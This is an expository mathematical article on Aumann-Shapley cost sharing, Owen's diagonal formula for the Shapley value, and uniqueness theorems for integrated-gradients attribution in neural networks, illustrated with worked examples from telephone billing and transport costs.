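# Aumann-Shapley cost sharing and uniqueness theorems for path attribution methods

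## Dividing a function's value among its inputs: definitions and one worked example

Aumann-Shapley cost sharing is a rule for dividing a joint cost among the goods that cause it. It charges each good its marginal cost (the cost of producing slightly more of it), averaged as the output of all goods grows in fixed proportion from zero to its actual level. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups can divide what they produce together. Lloyd Shapley published a formula for such divisions in 1953, and Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls suggesting in 1962 that Shapley's axioms could be reinterpreted. In their 1974 book, *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the formula to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. Economists then turned this extension into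 a way of setting prices. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied the same formula to neural networks under the name integrated gradients, to measure how much each pixel or word of an input contributes to a prediction.

Much of the rule's appeal comes from uniqueness theorems. Such a theorem lists a few properties, called axioms, that any acceptable division should have, and proves that only one rule, or one family of rules, has them all. Anyone who accepts the axioms then has to accept the rule. But the theorems depend on assumptions about the function being divided. A result about costs that never fall as production rises may not hold for a neural network, whose output can rise or fall as an input increases.

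### One problem in two settings

Suppose a factory makes two goods and receives one bill. If the bill is 3x₁ + 5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities, there is nothing to argue about: the first good owes 3x₁ and the second 5x₂. The difficulty starts when the goods interact. Take

C(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂²

with demands of 1 and 2. The total is 4, yet either good alone would cost nothing, so neither has a cost of its own to pay.

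A cost function gives the total cost of serving a list of demands, with zero cost at zero demand. A model that scores images or loan applications also turns a list of numbers into one number. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat the model as the cost function, the features as the players, and the attributions as the cost shares. An attribution method is a rule that takes a function F, an input x and a baseline x′ and gives each input coordinate a number, its share. The baseline is the reference input from which change is measured. In cost sharing it is zero demand. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image models and, for text models, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode the words.

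Cost sharing and attribution differ in ways that matter for the theorems. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that attribution can start from any values and that its function may decrease as well as increase. A negative cost share makes no sense, but a negative attribution can make sense because a feature may have lowered the score.

### Paths and line integrals

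A partial derivative is the rate at which a function changes when one coordinate moves and the others are held fixed. For a cost function, it is the marginal cost of one good. In the example, the marginal cost of good 1 is x₂² and that of good 2 is 2x₁x₂, and both equal 4 at the demands (1, 2). Charging every unit its final marginal cost would collect 4 from good 1 and 8 from good 2, which is three times the actual cost. The charges are too high because marginal costs rise as output grows, so earlier units add less to the total than the last ones do.

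The remedy is to build output up gradually and keep accounts along the way. Divide the journey from baseline to input into many small steps. At each step, multiply the small movement of coordinate i by the partial derivative at the current point, and credit the product to i. As the steps shrink, the sum of these credits approaches a line integral. If γ(t) is the position at time t, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, the share of coordinate i is

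zᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which coordinate i is moving. This is the path-method formula. A path method moves from baseline to input along one chosen path and credits each coordinate with the change its own movement causes. Sun and Sundararajan read it as a long chain of tiny counterfactuals, each asking what happens if one variable changes slightly and the rest do not.

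In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) show geometrically how the path affects each input's share. Let F = x₁x₂ and take a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, so the share of x₁ is the area under the path in the unit square, and the share of x₂ is the area above it. Every rising path between these corners divides the square into two areas that add up to 1, and the path alone determines the size of each.

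On a straight line every coordinate moves at constant speed, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which comes out of the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

This is the integrated gradients formula. When the baseline is zero and F is a cost function, it is the Aumann-Shapley method. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, write it as a price per unit, which is the integral without the factor in front. They describe this price as the uniform average of marginal cost along the diagonal. For a neural network, the integral takes little computation. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it with 20 to 300 evaluations of the gradient, the list of all partial derivatives.

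An example from Sun and Sundararajan applies the formula with a nonzero baseline. A firm's spending on a foreign part is the product of quantity, price and exchange rate. Quantity goes from 4 to 5, price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the partial derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which total 130.5, more than the actual rise of 86. The straight-line formula gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

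Sun and Sundararajan reject the method of running a cost-sharing rule twice, from zero to the new values and from zero to the old ones, and subtracting the results, because it ignores how the function behaves between the two points. Here the subtraction would assign 28⅔ to each factor, because the Aumann-Shapley method splits a plain product of three variables equally. The price would get the same share as the quantity, although the price rose twelvefold and the quantity rose by a quarter. Even a factor that had not changed would get a third of the total change.

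A weighted average of path methods, called a mixture, is also an attribution method. The weights may depend on the input and baseline but not on the function. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proves that a large class of cost-sharing rules consists of exactly these mixtures. The best-known mixture is the Shapley-Shubik method, which raises the coordinates one at a time from baseline to final value and averages the results over all possible orders.

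### Five axioms

Five properties recur throughout the literature, sometimes under other names.

- Additivity: the shares for a sum of functions are the sums of the shares. If labour costs x₁x₂² and materials cost 3x₁, good 1 pays its share of the labour bill plus its share of the materials bill. Linearity adds scaling by constants, so that doubling the function doubles every share.
- Dummy: a coordinate on which the function never depends gets zero. A third good that costs nothing to make in any quantity pays nothing.
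- Completeness: the shares add up to the function's change from baseline to input. On a bill of 4, shares of 1 and 3 pass and shares of 4 and 8 do not.
- Positivity: if the function never falls as coordinates move from baseline to input, no share is negative. A customer whose orders can only add to the cost never receives a payment.
- Scale invariance: changing a coordinate's units leaves the shares unchanged. A steel buyer owes the same whether the order is in kilograms or tons. For attribution the axiom also covers the zero point, as in a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

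Every path method satisfies the additivity and dummy axioms, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and a coordinate that never affects the function has a partial derivative of zero.

Completeness takes one more step. By the chain rule, the rate at which F changes along the path is

d/dt F(γ(t)) = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and each term of the sum on the right into one coordinate's share. This is the fundamental theorem for line integrals, and it holds for any path. A mixture also satisfies completeness, because the average of numbers that all equal F(x) − F(x′) is F(x) − F(x′). The argument needs F to be smooth enough along the path. Networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and decision trees can violate this condition. So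 can some ordinary cost functions, for which Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, found a substitute.

Positivity depends on the path. A monotone path is one on which no coordinate reverses direction. If costs never fall as output rises and every output only grows along the path, then the two factors inside the integral, marginal cost and speed, are always zero or more, and so is their product. If a feature instead decreases from its baseline, and the function never falls as it does so, both factors are zero or less and their product is still non-negative.

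A path that doubles back can give a good a negative share. In the example, the path could start with a detour that raises good 2 to 2, raises good 1 to 1, lowers good 2 to zero and then lowers good 1 to zero. The detour ends where it began and doesn't change the total, but it credits good 1 with 4 and good 2 with −4. The straight line to (1, 2) then adds 4/3 and 8/3, so the shares are 16/3 and −4/3. They still sum to 4, but good 2 is paid for being produced. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, use detours of this kind to challenge several uniqueness claims about model attribution. Cost-sharing theory had avoided the problem by requiring shares to be non-negative.

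### Three divisions of the same bill

Three well-known methods divide the bill of 4 for C = x₁x₂² at demands (1, 2), and they disagree.

The Aumann-Shapley method follows the straight line, so at time t the outputs are t and 2t. The marginal cost of good 1 is then (2t)² = 4t², and that of good 2 is 2 · t · 2t, also 4t². The average of 4t² from t = 0 to t = 1 is 4/3, so each good has a price of 4/3 per unit. One unit of good 1 and two units of good 2 give shares of (4/3, 8/3). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the straight line from the baseline always splits a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, here 1 to 2.

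The serial method raises all coordinates at equal speed and stops each one when it reaches its final value. It extends a formula that Moulin and Shenker (1992) proposed in *Serial Cost Sharing* for agents who share one technology. In the example, both outputs first rise together to (1, 1), where the cost is 1. This adds ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 to good 1's share and ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3 to good 2's. Good 1 has then reached its demand, so only good 2 increases, from 1 to 2. The cost rises from 1 to 4, and the method charges all 3 of the increase to good 2. The shares are (1/3, 11/3).

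The Shapley-Shubik method averages the cost shares over the two orders in which the goods can be added. If good 1 is added first, it adds no cost because good 2 is absent, and good 2 then adds the full cost of 4, so the shares are (0, 4). If good 2 is added first, the shares are (4, 0). The average is (2, 2).

All the paths are monotone, so all three methods satisfy completeness, positivity, additivity and dummy, and these four axioms give no reason to prefer one answer over another. Two small changes to the problem distinguish the methods. The first measures good 2 in half-units, which makes its demand 4 and the cost function x₁x₂²/4. The second replaces the original cost function with (x₁ + x₂)³, whose value at the original demands is 27.

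| Method | x₁x₂² at (1, 2) | Same bill, good 2 in half-units | (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | (4/3, 8/3) | (4/3, 8/3) | (9, 18) |
| Serial | (1/3, 11/3) | (1/12, 47/12) | (4, 23) |
| Shapley-Shubik | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (10, 17) |

Scale invariance rules out the serial method, which raises all coordinates at equal speed, because speeds that are equal in one set of units are unequal in another. The other two methods are both scale invariant, but only the Aumann-Shapley method satisfies proportionality, which requires shares to be proportional to the coordinates whenever the function depends only on their sum. With demands of 1 and 2 and a total of 27, the proportional shares are (9, 18).

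In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (1999), Friedman and Moulin consider methods that satisfy additivity and dummy. They show that the Aumann-Shapley method is the only one that also satisfies scale invariance and proportionality. If scale invariance is instead paired with demand monotonicity, which requires that a larger demand never lower one's own share, the remaining methods are the weighted averages over orders, including the Shapley-Shubik method. The serial method is the only one that satisfies both demand monotonicity and a cap on cost shares when the goods are of one kind.

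Intuition about particular functions does not settle the choice either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a function in which one variable is raised to the hundredth power and another to the first. The Shapley-Shubik method splits the function's value equally, which they find naive, while the straight line assigns 100/101 of it to the variable with the larger exponent. This example seems to strongly favor the straight line, but the better answer is less clear for the minimum of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at the values 1 and 3. The straight line gives x₁ the whole value, since x₁ is the smaller input along the whole path, and the Shapley-Shubik method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call a preference between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

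Most theoretical work since 1953 has therefore focused on which axioms uniquely determine which method, and for which functions. Samet and Tauman give a new proof of the 1982 pricing theorem, which they credit to independent work by Billera and Heath and by Mirman and Tauman.

| Date | Authors | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Shapley | A few axioms force one division of a group's total: each member's added value, averaged over all orders of joining. |
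| 1974 | Aumann and Shapley | The value extends to a continuum of players, where it averages marginal contributions along a diagonal. |
| 1982 | Billera and Heath; Mirman and Tauman; Samet and Tauman | Only Aumann-Shapley prices cover the cost exactly and meet four other axioms. |
| 1992 | Moulin and Shenker | Agents who share a technology with decreasing returns can divide its cost by the serial formula. |
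| 1999 | Friedman and Moulin | Different pairs of further axioms single out the Aumann-Shapley method, the serial method and the averages over orders. |
| 2001 | Haimanko | A unique rule exists for two classes of cost functions without a gradient everywhere. |
| 2004 | Friedman | Additive cost-sharing rules that satisfy dummy are mixtures of path methods. |
| 2017 | Sundararajan and colleagues | Only path methods satisfy the basic attribution axioms, and integrated gradients is the only symmetry-preserving one. |
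| 2021 | Lerma and Lucas | Other symmetry-preserving path methods exist. |
| 2022 | Lundstrom and colleagues | The 2017 claim about path methods is false as it stands; adding positivity repairs it for mixtures of monotone paths. |
| 2023 | Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | Several stronger sets of axioms do single out integrated gradients. |

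## The Shapley value as an integral along a diagonal

Shapley's 1953 formula concerns players who either take part or stay out. Unlike the straight-line formula of integrated gradients, it contains no quantities, path or derivatives. A theorem Guillermo Owen published in 1972 connects the two by rewriting Shapley's average over orders as an integral along the diagonal of a cube.

### Cooperative games and random orders

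A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S), called its worth, to every coalition S (any subset of the players). The empty coalition has worth zero. The worth may be what the members can earn together or, in cost sharing, what it costs to serve them. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the change in worth when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

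Let the players enter a room one at a time, with all n! orders equally likely, and pay each one the marginal contribution to the group already inside. The Shapley value φᵢ is player i's average payment. A particular coalition S with s members makes up the whole group ahead of i in s!(n − 1 − s)! of the orders, so

φᵢ = Σ_S [s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions that do not contain i.

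Suppose player 1 holds a patent and players 2 and 3 each own a factory that can make the product. A coalition is worth 1 if it contains player 1 and at least one factory owner, and 0 otherwise. If the players join in the order 1, 2, 3, player 2 raises the coalition's worth from 0 to 1. In the order 1, 3, 2, player 3 does. In the other four orders, player 1 does, because at least one factory owner has already joined. Averaging each player's contribution over the six orders gives the Shapley value, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

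Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies symmetry as well as additivity, dummy and completeness, with players in place of coordinates. Symmetry means that interchangeable players receive the same amount. Game theorists call completeness "efficiency".

The proof breaks a game into simple pieces. In the piece for a coalition T, a coalition is worth c if it contains all of T and zero otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so each gets c divided by the size of T. If c may be negative, every game is a sum of such pieces in exactly one way, so additivity determines all the payments. The patent game is the piece for {1, 2} plus the piece for {1, 3} minus the piece for {1, 2, 3}. Player 1 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each factory owner gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

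### Owen's multilinear extension

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended the worth function from coalitions to the whole n-dimensional cube. Let each player j join with probability xⱼ, independently of the others. The multilinear extension f is the expected worth of the coalition that forms:

f(x) = Σ_S v(S) · Π_{j in S} xⱼ · Π_{j not in S} (1 − xⱼ)

At a corner of the cube every probability is 0 or 1, so the coalition is certain and f equals its worth. Between the corners, f is linear in each coordinate when the others are fixed. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that each game has only one such extension.

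For the patent game, the expected worth is the probability that player 1 joins and at least one factory owner does too:

f = x₁(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃)

Multiplied out, this is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃, which has one term for each of the three pieces in Shapley's proof.

Since f is linear in xᵢ, its partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ equals the value of f at xᵢ = 1 minus its value at xᵢ = 0. This difference is the expected worth with player i present minus the expected worth with i absent, which is i's expected marginal contribution to a random coalition of the other players.

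### The diagonal formula

Owen's theorem states that

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(t, …, t) dt

The points (t, …, t) form the main diagonal of the cube, from all zeros to all ones. The integral along this diagonal is the integrated gradients formula for f with a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 1 and drops out.

The proof replaces the random order with random arrival times. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) also uses this device, for much larger games. Each player's arrival time is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Ties have probability zero and all orders are equally likely, so φᵢ is i's expected marginal contribution to the players who arrive earlier. If i arrives at time t, each other player has already arrived with probability t, independently of the rest. The earlier arrivals therefore form the random coalition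 that f describes at the point (t, …, t), and i's expected contribution to it is ∂f/∂xᵢ(t, …, t). Since t is uniform, averaging over it gives the integral.

*An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) outlines another proof, which is purely algebraic. At time t, a particular coalition of s other players is present with probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!, the weight in Shapley's formula.

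In the patent game, the derivative for player 1 is x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃, which becomes 2t − t² on the diagonal and integrates to 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The derivative for player 2 is x₁(1 − x₃), which becomes t − t² and integrates to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Player 3 also gets 1/6, and these values match the ones found by counting orders.

Arrival times also explain why the path has to be the diagonal. On any other rising path from all zeros to all ones, the height of coordinate j at time t is the probability that player j has arrived by then, and these probabilities now differ between players. Take the path (t², t, t), on which player 1 tends to come late. The path integral gives player 1

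∫₀¹ (2t − t²) · 2t dt = 5/6

and each factory owner 1/12. Player 1 gains because a late patent holder is more likely to find a factory owner already there. On the diagonal, no player has an advantage of this kind.

Shapley's sum has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for each player, but the integral can take far less arithmetic when f has a compact form. The 2025 paper treats games in which a coalition's worth is the probability that at least one member succeeds, where member i succeeds independently with probability pᵢ. Player i's value is then pᵢ times the integral of the product of (1 − pⱼt) over the other players j. For example, if two detectors catch a fault with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, their values are 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to the 0.9 probability that at least one catches it. When f has no compact form, the integral can be estimated by sampling. *DU-Shapley* (2023) describes a method that draws t at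 random, lets each other player join with probability t, and records player i's marginal contribution.

### Aumann and Shapley's continuum of players

In *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968), the first of a series of RAND Corporation studies, Aumann and Shapley began the work on non-atomic games that led to their 1974 book. Economists were using these games, which have a continuum of players, to model mass phenomena.

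The players are now the points of an interval, and the coalitions are its measurable subsets, those that can be assigned a size. A single player in a continuum receives nothing, so a value must assign payoffs to coalitions, and the payoff to a union of disjoint coalitions must be the sum of their payoffs. Aumann and Shapley required a value to be linear, efficient, symmetric (relabeling the players only relabels the payoffs) and positive (if adding players never lowers a coalition's worth, no payoff is negative).

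Such a value can be defined as a limit of finite games, but not by putting the whole continuum in random order. Aumann and Shapley proved that no probability distribution over orders of a continuum yields a value on any reasonable space of games, as Raut (2003) recounts in *Random Order Shapley Value*. For the finite games, we divide the population into many small blocks, treat each block as one player, and give the blocks uniform arrival times as before.

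Suppose the players are units of several goods, and let μᵢ(S) be the quantity of good i in coalition S. Each block has arrived by time t with probability t, so the expected quantity of good i that has arrived is t times its total. The variance is t(1 − t) times the sum of the squared block sizes. With 10,000 equal blocks, the standard deviation at t = 1/2 is 0.5% of the total, and it goes to zero as the blocks shrink. This holds for all the goods at once, so the group that has arrived by time t contains very nearly the fraction t of each good. *Values and Derivatives* calls such a group a "perfect sample" of the population.

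If the cost of serving a coalition depends only on its quantities of the goods, v(S) = f(μ₁(S), …, μₘ(S)), then every newcomer joins a group whose quantities lie close to the straight line from zero to the totals. The newcomer's marginal contribution is close to the marginal cost on that line. For smooth f the limit is

φ(S) = Σᵢ μᵢ(S) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(tμ₁(I), …, tμₘ(I)) dt

where I is the whole population. When the totals are the demands and S consists of all the units of good i, only one term of the sum remains, and it is good i's Aumann-Shapley cost share.

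Aumann and Shapley also proved that no other value exists on a large class of games. Their argument starts with games that depend on a single measure μ with total 1, say v = g(μ). Any rearrangement of the players that preserves μ leaves the game unchanged, so by symmetry it must leave the payoffs unchanged too. Only multiples of μ have this property, and efficiency makes the multiple g(1). A product of two such measures then follows from

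μ₁μ₂ = 2((μ₁ + μ₂)/2)² − ½μ₁² − ½μ₂²

Each term on the right is a constant times the square of a single measure with total 1. The value is therefore (μ₁ + μ₂) − ½μ₁ − ½μ₂ = ½μ₁ + ½μ₂, an equal split between the two goods. Similar identities determine the value for all polynomials, and positivity gives the continuity needed to extend it to their limits.

This argument applies to a class of games called pNA. The class consists of all weighted sums of powers of non-atomic measures (measures that give each single player size zero) and the limits of such sums in a norm that measures how much a coalition's worth rises and falls as the coalition grows. Every continuously differentiable function of finitely many non-atomic measures belongs to pNA, provided the function is zero at zero. A second theorem covers a wider class, bv′NA, which allows certain jumps. One example is a vote in which a coalition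 wins once it holds 60 percent of the shares. In that game, each group of small shareholders receives a value equal to its fraction of the shares.

Neyman notes that no value exists on the space of all non-atomic games. Defining a value as a limit of the Shapley values of finite games can also fail, even for simple functions. Aumann and Shapley's example is the minimum of three independent measures with equal totals, as when a product needs equal numbers of three kinds of part. The three quantities are equal everywhere on the diagonal, so the function has a kink at every point along it. Small sampling errors then determine which part is scarcest, and the limit depends on how the population is divided into blocks.

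The 1974 book left open whether every value satisfying the axioms must depend only on the diagonal. Neyman (1977), in *Continuous Values Are Diagonal*, proved that every continuous value does. Such a value therefore assigns the same payoffs to two cost functions that agree for all coalitions that are nearly perfect samples, even if the functions differ elsewhere.

### Splitting a demand into small units

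The move from a finite game to the diagonal is easy to follow with the bill from the previous section, C = x₁x₂² at demands (1, 2). Let good 1 be a single player, and split the demand for good 2 into b equal units, each of them a player. When good 1 arrives, the number k of good 2's units already present is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to b. The arrival of good 1 raises the cost from zero to (2k/b)², so its Shapley value is the average of 4(k/b)² over these b + 1 cases, which works out to

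4/3 + 2/(3b)

The units of good 2 together pay the rest.

| Units of good 2 | Share of good 1 | Share of good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.667 | 2.333 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1.34 | 2.66 |
| Limit | 4/3 | 8/3 |

The first row is the Shapley-Shubik method, which treats each good as one player, and the last is the Aumann-Shapley method. As b grows, the average of 4(k/b)² approaches the integral of 4t² from 0 to 1, which is good 1's share along the straight line. Splitting good 1 as well would not change these numbers, because the cost is linear in x₁.

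Neyman gives the general result. For any continuously differentiable function and any fraction, however small, each unit's Shapley value differs from the diagonal integral by at most that fraction of the unit's size, provided all the units are small enough. Sun and Sundararajan describe the same limit with random walks. The Shapley-Shubik method follows random walks along the edges of the box between baseline and input. As the box is divided into a finer grid, random walks on the grid concentrate around the diagonal.

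When a good comes only in whole units, the splitting stops at single units. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2005) studies the rule that makes each unit a player. In the example, this rule gives the second row of the table. *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (Billera, Heath and Raanan, 1978) instead uses the non-atomic value to set prices for a large number of small users.

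### When the straight line gives the Shapley value

By the diagonal formula, integrated gradients computes a game's Shapley values when it is applied to the game's multilinear extension along the straight line from all zeros to all ones. It generally does not compute Shapley values when applied to the original function.

A function F, a baseline x′ and an input x define a game in which each coordinate is a player. The worth of a coalition is the value of F when its members are at their input values and the other coordinates are at the baseline, minus F(x′). The Shapley value of this game is the Shapley-Shubik attribution. By Owen's theorem, it is also the straight-line attribution of the game's multilinear extension f. Integrated gradients integrates along the same line but uses the gradient of F instead of f. Apart from the constant F(x′), F and f agree at the corners of the box between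 x′ and x, but they can differ everywhere else.

For the bill x₁x₂², let p₁ and p₂ be the fractions of the two demands. Then F = 4p₁p₂² and f = 4p₁p₂. Both rise from 0 to 4 along the diagonal, but at the midpoint F is 1/2 and f is 1. Integrating the partial derivatives along the diagonal gives cost shares of (4/3, 8/3) for F and (2, 2) for f.

If F is itself multilinear (linear in each coordinate separately), it equals f up to that constant and the two methods agree. They still agree if F also includes added functions of single coordinates. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the methods agree for every baseline and input only when F has this form. The methods can also agree on other functions from a particular baseline. For example, both split x₁²x₂² equally from a baseline of zero, whatever the demands. But from (0, 1) to (1, 2) the function rises by 4, of which the straight-line method credits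 x₁ with 17/6 and the Shapley-Shubik method credits it with 5/2.

For a neural network with n input features, the Shapley-Shubik method needs the network's output on 2ⁿ hybrid inputs, which have some features at their actual values and the rest at the baseline. Integrated gradients needs only the gradients on the straight line between the baseline and the input, where every feature has moved the same fraction of the way from its baseline value to its actual value.

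## Telephone billing at Cornell and the 1982 axioms for Aumann-Shapley prices

Four years after Aumann and Shapley's book appeared, Billera and colleagues used the value of a non-atomic game to set internal telephone rates at Cornell University. Cornell bought telephone service in bulk and wanted fair rates that would recover the full cost from many small users. Samet and Tauman report that the university adopted the resulting prices. But in their survey in *Cost Allocation*, a volume edited by Young (1985), Biddle and Steinberg conclude that the methods in the theoretical literature had so far had little effect on accounting practice.

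### Why marginal-cost prices miss the total

In economic theory, the usual price is marginal cost at the current output. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) point out in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems* that such prices recover the total cost for every list of demands only if multiplying all outputs by a number multiplies the cost by the same number. Bulk buying violates this condition because the last units are cheaper than the first.

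Take some invented figures. A supplier lists day calls at 20 per unit and evening calls at 14, and deducts a discount equal to the square of the total number of units:

C(x₁, x₂) = 20x₁ + 14x₂ − (x₁ + x₂)²

With demands of 4 and 2, the list charges are 108, the discount is 36 and the bill is 72. The marginal costs are then 8 and 2, so marginal-cost prices recover 4 · 8 + 2 · 2 = 36, half the bill. When both demands are at a fraction t of their final levels, the marginal costs are 20 − 12t and 14 − 12t. The Aumann-Shapley prices are the averages of these costs over t from 0 to 1, which are 14 and 8, and they recover the full bill, 4 · 14 + 2 · 8 = 72.

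When capacity is short, marginal-cost prices collect too much rather than too little. Samet and colleagues describe two depots with 20 units each and two destinations that need 20 units each. Shipping a unit from the first depot costs 10 to destination 1 and 15 to destination 2. From the second depot, it costs 1,000 and 1,500. The cheapest plan supplies destination 1 from the expensive depot and destination 2 from the cheap one, which costs 20,300 in total. Marginal-cost prices are 1,000 and 1,005, which would collect 40,100. Charging each destination for its own shipments recovers the exact total, but destination 1 then pays 1,000 per unit and destination 2 pays 15, even though destination 1 is cheaper to reach from either depot.

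The Aumann-Shapley prices are 505 and 510. As both demands grow together from zero, the cheap depot supplies everything until they reach half their final levels, at marginal costs of 10 and 15. In the second half, the marginal costs are 1,000 and 1,005. Each price is the average of the marginal costs in the two halves, and together the prices recover the total cost of 20,300 exactly. This cost function has a kink at the halfway point, and Samet and colleagues extended the pricing theorem to cover functions of this kind.

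The players in the pricing game are the units of the goods, which Samet and colleagues picture as several types of corn piled into one heap. One could instead make each customer a player and apply the ordinary Shapley value. Mirman, Tauman and Zang object in their chapter of Young's volume that the contribution of each good would then depend on how the customers divided the total demand among themselves, even if the total stayed the same. A single price per unit prevents this, and customers who rearrange their orders without changing the total gain nothing as a group.

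### The five axioms

An administrator may not see why the value of a game with infinitely many players should determine a telephone rate. In 1982 Billera and Heath, in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, and Mirman and Tauman, in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, independently derived the same prices without a game, by imposing conditions directly on prices. In the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), Tauman describes both papers as translations of Aumann and Shapley's axioms into economic terms. Samet and Tauman also study the case where prices are not required to cover the cost.

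They define a price mechanism as a rule P that takes a cost function F and a list of demands α, for any number of goods m, and gives each good i a price per unit, Pᵢ(F, α). Their axioms are:

- Rescaling: if G(x) = F(λ₁x₁, …, λₘxₘ) for positive numbers λᵢ, then Pᵢ(G, α) = λᵢPᵢ(F, (λ₁α₁, …, λₘαₘ)). The price per ton is 1,000 times the price per kilogram.
- Consistency: if F(x) = G(x₁ + … + xₘ), then every good has the price P(G, α₁ + … + αₘ). Red cars and blue cars that enter the cost only through the total number of cars have the same price, which is the price of a car.
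- Additivity: if F = G + H, then P(F, α) = P(G, α) + P(H, α).
- Positivity: if F never falls as outputs rise within the range from zero to α, then no price is negative.
- Cost sharing: Σᵢ αᵢPᵢ(F, α) = F(α).

Multiplying prices by demands turns these axioms into scale invariance, proportionality, additivity, positivity and completeness. The dummy axiom is not listed because it follows from the others. Mirman, Tauman and Zang arrive at the same five conditions from accounting practice. Average cost has the corresponding properties when there is a single product, and they look for a way to extend it to several products that preserves those properties.

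The Shapley-Shubik method fails consistency, as the earlier cost (x₁ + x₂)³ showed, although it satisfies the other four axioms.

Additivity also rules out multiplying all marginal-cost prices by whatever number makes them cover the bill. In the telephone example that number is 2, which gives shares of 64 for day calls and 8 for evening calls. If the supplier instead sends the list charges and the discount as separate invoices, the university can apply the same method to each. The list charges give 80 and 28. The discount has a marginal value of 12 per unit, which would return 72 instead of 36, so the method halves it and returns 24 and 12. The net shares are then 56 and 16, so what users owe would depend on whether the supplier sends one invoice or two.

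Samet and Tauman show that additivity, which may seem too mathematically convenient to be a principle of fairness, follows from two simpler conditions. Under separability, if a firm makes cars and shoes independently, the price of a car depends only on the cost of cars. Under aggregation, the price of a bundle containing one unit of each of two goods is the sum of their prices. If F = G + H, each good can be treated as a bundle of two copies, where G is the cost of the first set of copies and H is the cost of the second. By separability, the copies have the prices that G and H give separately. Bundling each good's two copies restores the original cost F, so by aggregation each good's price under F is the sum of its prices under G and H.

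The domain consists of all functions that are continuously differentiable on non-negative outputs and equal zero at zero. These functions may decrease, as the discount does when it is invoiced separately. Samet and Tauman note that non-decreasing functions would be enough for their basic characterization. This is because adding c(x₁ + … + xₘ) to a smooth function makes it non-decreasing over the relevant range if c is large enough, and additivity then recovers the original function's price by subtraction.

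### Three theorems about marginal costs on the diagonal

Theorem A describes every rule that satisfies the first four axioms, without cost sharing. For each such rule there is exactly one non-negative measure μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that

Pᵢ(F, α) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(tα) dμ(t)

for all cost functions and all non-zero demands. Conversely, every such measure gives a rule that satisfies the four axioms. A measure here is a way of placing weight on the stages of production, from t = 0, where nothing has been made, to t = 1, where output equals demand. The formula uses marginal costs only on the straight line from zero to α. The four axioms therefore exclude every other path even before anyone requires the prices to cover the cost.

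Putting all the weight at t = 1 gives marginal-cost prices, and spreading a total weight of 1 uniformly gives Aumann-Shapley prices. The table applies these two measures and three others to the telephone bill of 72 at demands (4, 2) and to the earlier bill of 4 for x₁x₂² at demands (1, 2).

| Weight on the diagonal | Telephone prices | Revenue (bill 72) | Prices for x₁x₂² | Revenue (bill 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
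| All at the start | (20, 14) | 108 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| All at the midpoint | (14, 8) | 72 | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Half at each end | (14, 8) | 72 | (2, 2) | 6 |
| All at the end | (8, 2) | 36 | (4, 4) | 12 |
| Uniform | (14, 8) | 72 | (4/3, 4/3) | 4 |

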